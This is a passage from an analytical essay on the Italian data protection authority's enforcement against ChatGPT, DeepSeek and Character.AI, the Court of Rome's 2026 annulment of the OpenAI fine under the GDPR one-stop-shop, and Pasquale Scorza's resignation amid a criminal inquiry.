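Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, said in April 2023 that young people, companies and start-ups were using ChatGPT for work and that Italy risked falling behind the rest of Europe. In legal terms, the complaint is that the Garante could have set deadlines and left the service running. The Garante's later conduct gives this some support, because it let ChatGPT return before OpenAI had a system to verify ages, even though the lack of age checks was one of the grounds for the order.

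A defender of the order can reply that OpenAI made its changes within weeks of losing its Italian users, after failing to make them in the previous four months. That shows the pressure worked, but not that a firm deadline would have failed. When Scorza denied in May 2023 that the Garante opposed innovation, he was answering a charge about its motives. In his remark about fundamental rights, he went further and accepted that proportionality is the right test, but he did not explain why the order met it.

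Critics also worry that such orders drive investment away. None of these studies measured investment, but the shares of exposed Italian companies did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT's return. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors remained uncertain about privacy rules. Critics can count Bard's late arrival in Europe as months without a useful product, but on Scorza's view a developer should take the time to comply before a launch.

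The order came without public warning, which probably made it more harmful than it had to be. Il Foglio called it the first of its kind and rather disruptive. Developers can plan for a duty they know about, and investors can factor it into share prices. If the Garante had published its expectations for chatbots before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI would have had the same duties, but Italian users might not have lost the service.

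## Acting early and standing firm against large technology firms

Even if a regulator publishes its expectations in advance, some companies will launch without meeting them, and the regulator must then decide how fast to intervene. Scorza wanted it to act quickly, even if that meant making mistakes and becoming unpopular, both of which he had acknowledged at the Privacy Laws & Business conference in July 2024.

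The case for speed is that a rule does little for people if the regulator enforces it years late. If a twelve-year-old signs up to a chatbot that has no age check, a fine four years later may deter other companies, but it will not have protected her. But a regulator who acts before knowing the facts may stop a lawful product. Scorza's tolerance of mistakes therefore makes more sense for urgent, temporary orders, which the regulator can lift within weeks, than for large final fines.

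The legal case for firmness is simpler, because the GDPR has no exemption for large companies, or for foreign ones that offer services in the EU. In practice, though, a company with no staff or property in Italy can more easily ignore an Italian order, a problem the Garante faced in January 2025.

### DeepSeek

Two companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, run the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The Garante asked them what personal data they collected, where they got it, what legal basis they had for processing it and whether they kept it on servers in China. It also asked how they had trained the model and what they told people whose data they had scraped from the web.

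The companies removed the app from Italian app stores and replied that they had not entered the Italian market, did not intend to, and were not subject to the GDPR. Yet according to Romano (2025) in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, people who had already registered could still use the service. On 30 January 2025, the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It used the same GDPR article as it had against OpenAI, but Romano describes this limitation as definitive, not temporary. The Garante found that the companies had no privacy notice in Italian, stated no legal basis, stored data in China in breach of the security rules and had appointed no representative in the EU. It also treated their reply as a breach of the duty to cooperate.

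Scorza defended the order in a television interview. The news agency Italpress reported his remarks in *DeepSeek, Scorza (Garante Privacy) “Regole valgono per tutti i Paesi”*. He said the companies had twenty days to answer but simply denied the Garante's jurisdiction while still providing the service, which left no alternative but to order a stop. He said the rules apply to all countries. He hoped such orders would not have to become standard procedure, and said the Garante would step back if DeepSeek really was not operating in Italy.

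On this account, a firm regulator asks questions first and stops a service only when the company refuses to engage. The Garante was less patient with OpenAI in 2023. The first request for information mentioned in the later court judgment is dated 4 April, five days after the Garante's emergency order.

The DeepSeek order also shows how much a regulator's power depends on whether the company wants to operate in its market. OpenAI changed its product within weeks because it wanted its Italian users back, whereas DeepSeek's operators said they had no interest in the Italian market. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the ban was still in force in March 2026 and credits it with effectively excluding the service from Italy. However, the companies had withdrawn the app from Italian stores before the order, so it is hard to say how much the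 order added.

Romano calls Italy a forerunner because South Korea, Australia and Taiwan later restricted DeepSeek too. Those governments cited security risks as well as unclear data practices, so their decisions are weak evidence that they accepted the Garante's legal reasoning.

Some people inside the Garante doubted that countries should act individually. In March 2025, an unnamed senior official said that AI providers should face global enforcement rather than national measures (Newman, 2025, *AI enforcement should be handled at global level, Italian official says*). The official gave the GDPR and the AI Act as examples, so they probably meant enforcement across the EU.

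### The OpenAI fine in court

OpenAI answered the Garante's questions but challenged its penalty. Decision 755 had fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio, on television, online and in newspapers. The court challenge automatically suspended the campaign. In March 2025 the Court of Rome also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provided a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. A year later a single judge annulled the whole decision.

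The outcome depended on the order of events, which the judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), sets out in detail.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | A fault exposes some ChatGPT users' data |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its emergency order |
| 19 May 2023 | OpenAI answers the first request for information |
| 6 October 2023 | The Garante sends a second request |
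| 20 November 2023 | OpenAI answers it |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante notifies OpenAI of the alleged breaches |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 11 April 2024 | The Garante holds the final hearing |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts Decision 755 |
| 21 March 2025 | The court suspends the fine |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision |

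Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, cross-border cases are led by the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment, in cooperation with the other authorities concerned. A company without an EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act in its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT.

The GDPR does not expressly say what happens if a company sets up in the EU in the middle of a case. The judge relied on the EDPB's July 2019 opinion, which is not binding but which she treated as authoritative. In the EDPB's view, a pending case moves to the new lead authority, and only a final decision fixes which authority is competent. OpenAI's case was still pending on 15 February 2024. The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the sanction proceedings in January, but held that it should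 have transferred them to Ireland as soon as the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary.

The Garante argued that the one-stop-shop applied only to continuing breaches. It had sent those to Ireland and punished only the breaches that had ended before February 2024. The EDPB had written that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, and the two sides disagreed about that word. The judge read it as a remark about frequency, since a long-running breach is more likely to overlap with a company's move, and concluded that the rule also covers finished breaches. She added that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the breaches before it knew whether the authority had the power to decide the case.

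The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of a breach should determine who can punish it. The judge replied that the law had stayed the same and only the facts had changed.

Three exceptions can leave a cross-border case with a national authority: the case affects people only in that authority's country, it needs urgent provisional measures, or the lead authority declines to handle it. The judge found that none applied. She also noted that other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

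This decided the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, and the judge did not rule on the other nine. Those included whether the GDPR applied from the day of the launch, whether OpenAI had committed the breaches and whether the fine was proportionate. The judge therefore did not clear OpenAI or reject the Garante's reading of the GDPR. Each side had to pay its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

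### Who can judge the launch now

According to a briefing by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the Irish authority will presumably take up the allegations. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that it can. They argue that an authority takes the leading role because the company is established in its country, so the role does not cover conduct that ended before the company was established there. If they are right, the judgment has removed the Garante's power without giving it to any other authority.

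OpenAI had 72 hours to notify the authorities of its March 2023 data breach, and the trade publication PPC Land points out that this period ended before the company had incorporated its Irish subsidiary. Under the Court of Rome's reasoning, the Garante can no longer punish OpenAI for failing to notify it. If Christakis and Monga are right, the Irish authority cannot do so either, at least on behalf of people in Italy.

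They apply the same argument to DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek obtained recognition of an EU establishment a month before an authority was due to fine it, then on the Court of Rome's reasoning that fine and every other pending one would fall, even though the new lead authority might have no power over what happened earlier in other countries.

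Christakis and Monga also say that the court erased the distinction between finished and continuing breaches without examining it. The judge did give reasons for rejecting the distinction, but she did not ask which of OpenAI's breaches were over, so the criticism is only partly fair. Their point about the consequences is stronger. It can be hard to say when an inadequate privacy notice stops being a breach, but a missed 72-hour deadline has a clear date, so the judge's worry about uncertainty carries little weight there. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

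In June 2026, PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment and lists no appeal. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no authority other than the Garante, including Ireland's, had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026.

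The subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum article describes European enforcement as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". That was accurate for ChatGPT's launch but not for generative AI in general, because the Garante had also fined Replika's maker, whose court challenge was listed as pending. In July 2026, the Garante announced a fine of €158,000 for the US company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. The failings included an inadequate privacy notice and weak protection for minors.

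### What the annulment counts against

The annulment is not evidence against early action, because OpenAI had challenged only Decision 755 and the judge did not review the emergency order of March 2023. That order, not the fine, led the company to make its changes in April 2023. Even under the one-stop-shop, national authorities can adopt urgent measures for up to three months.

The criticism that the Garante finished too slowly is much stronger. Under the court's reasoning, the Garante would have kept its competence if it had reached a final decision before 15 February 2024. Instead, it waited more than four months after OpenAI's first answers before asking further questions, and adopted its decision more than nineteen months after the data breach. The Garante had to give OpenAI time to defend itself, and a case this complex could not have ended in a few weeks. But OpenAI had set up its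 Irish subsidiary in March 2023, so the Garante could have foreseen that the case might move to Ireland.

When Scorza said in July 2024 that the Garante would continue investigating OpenAI, the Irish authority had been the lead authority for five months. In the court's view, the Garante should have handed over the case by then. Scorza had warned that speed leads to mistakes, but the court overturned this fine because the Garante had kept the case too long.

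Italian law puts little pressure on the Garante to finish quickly. In three judgments in 2026, the Court of Cassation held that the Garante has 120 days to notify a company of alleged breaches after definitively establishing them. The final decision has no separate deadline, only a limit of five years from the breach, according to imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026). The rulings make a slow decision easier to defend in Italy, but a company can still open an office in Dublin before the Garante decides.

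The annulment is also a reason against purely national action, but only when a company has an EU establishment or acquires one before the final decision. Character.AI's operator was late to appoint an EU representative, which companies without an EU establishment must do. No lead authority could take over the case, so the Garante could finish it alone.

For companies based in Ireland, early action across the EU has to come mainly from the Irish authority. Critics say it is too soft. PPC Land cites a figure from the campaign group noyb that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on major companies, although many of those fines were under appeal. The authority's actions on AI have been more effective. It got Meta to pause training on public posts in 2024, and the pause lasted nearly a year and ended with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 it went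 to court over X's use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Neither result required a fine, and both protected people well beyond Ireland. They are good evidence for Scorza's view that regulators should act early, but they also suggest that a lead authority can achieve more than a national one acting alone.

### The inquiry and Scorza's resignation

On 15 January 2026, Italy's financial police searched the Garante's offices as part of a criminal inquiry into all four board members. The suspected offences were embezzlement and corruption, according to Prima Pagina News' *Roma* (2026). Rome prosecutors had opened the inquiry after the television programme *Report* examined the board's expenses.

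The prosecutors also suspected that personal relationships with companies had led to light penalties. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the case centred on a €44 million fine for Meta and a fine for the airline ITA Airways. The programme's presenter, Sigfrido Ranucci, described the Meta allegation differently, as a failure to fine the company over its first smart glasses, the Ray-Ban Stories.

Scorza resigned later that month. In his resignation statement, *#cosedaexgarante*, he denied any responsibility for the alleged conduct and called both the journalists' and the prosecutors' inquiries right, useful and valuable for democracy. The criminal inquiry was still under way in June 2026, according to Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026). By then Italy's Court of Auditors had separately challenged about €11,000 of the four members' spending in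 2021, and the members had not yet submitted their defence. Neither proceeding had established wrongdoing by Scorza.

He wrote that his only reason for leaving was the authority's credibility. The country needed a regulator whose authority was "not only effective but also perceived", he wrote, because without public trust it is almost impossible to protect a right that the most powerful dislike. This trust matters for his argument about large firms because, when a regulator takes a popular chatbot offline, most users cannot check its legal reasoning and have to trust that it treats companies alike. Suspicion that it has favoured one company makes it harder for them to trust the regulator, even if the suspicion later proves false.

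Scorza objected that legitimate inquiries could damage an independent authority before anyone had established who was responsible, and he blamed sensational reporting, social media algorithms and opportunistic politicians. He considered his departure unjust but necessary. But if a regulator must be seen as trustworthy, an unproven allegation can be enough to force out one who has done nothing wrong.
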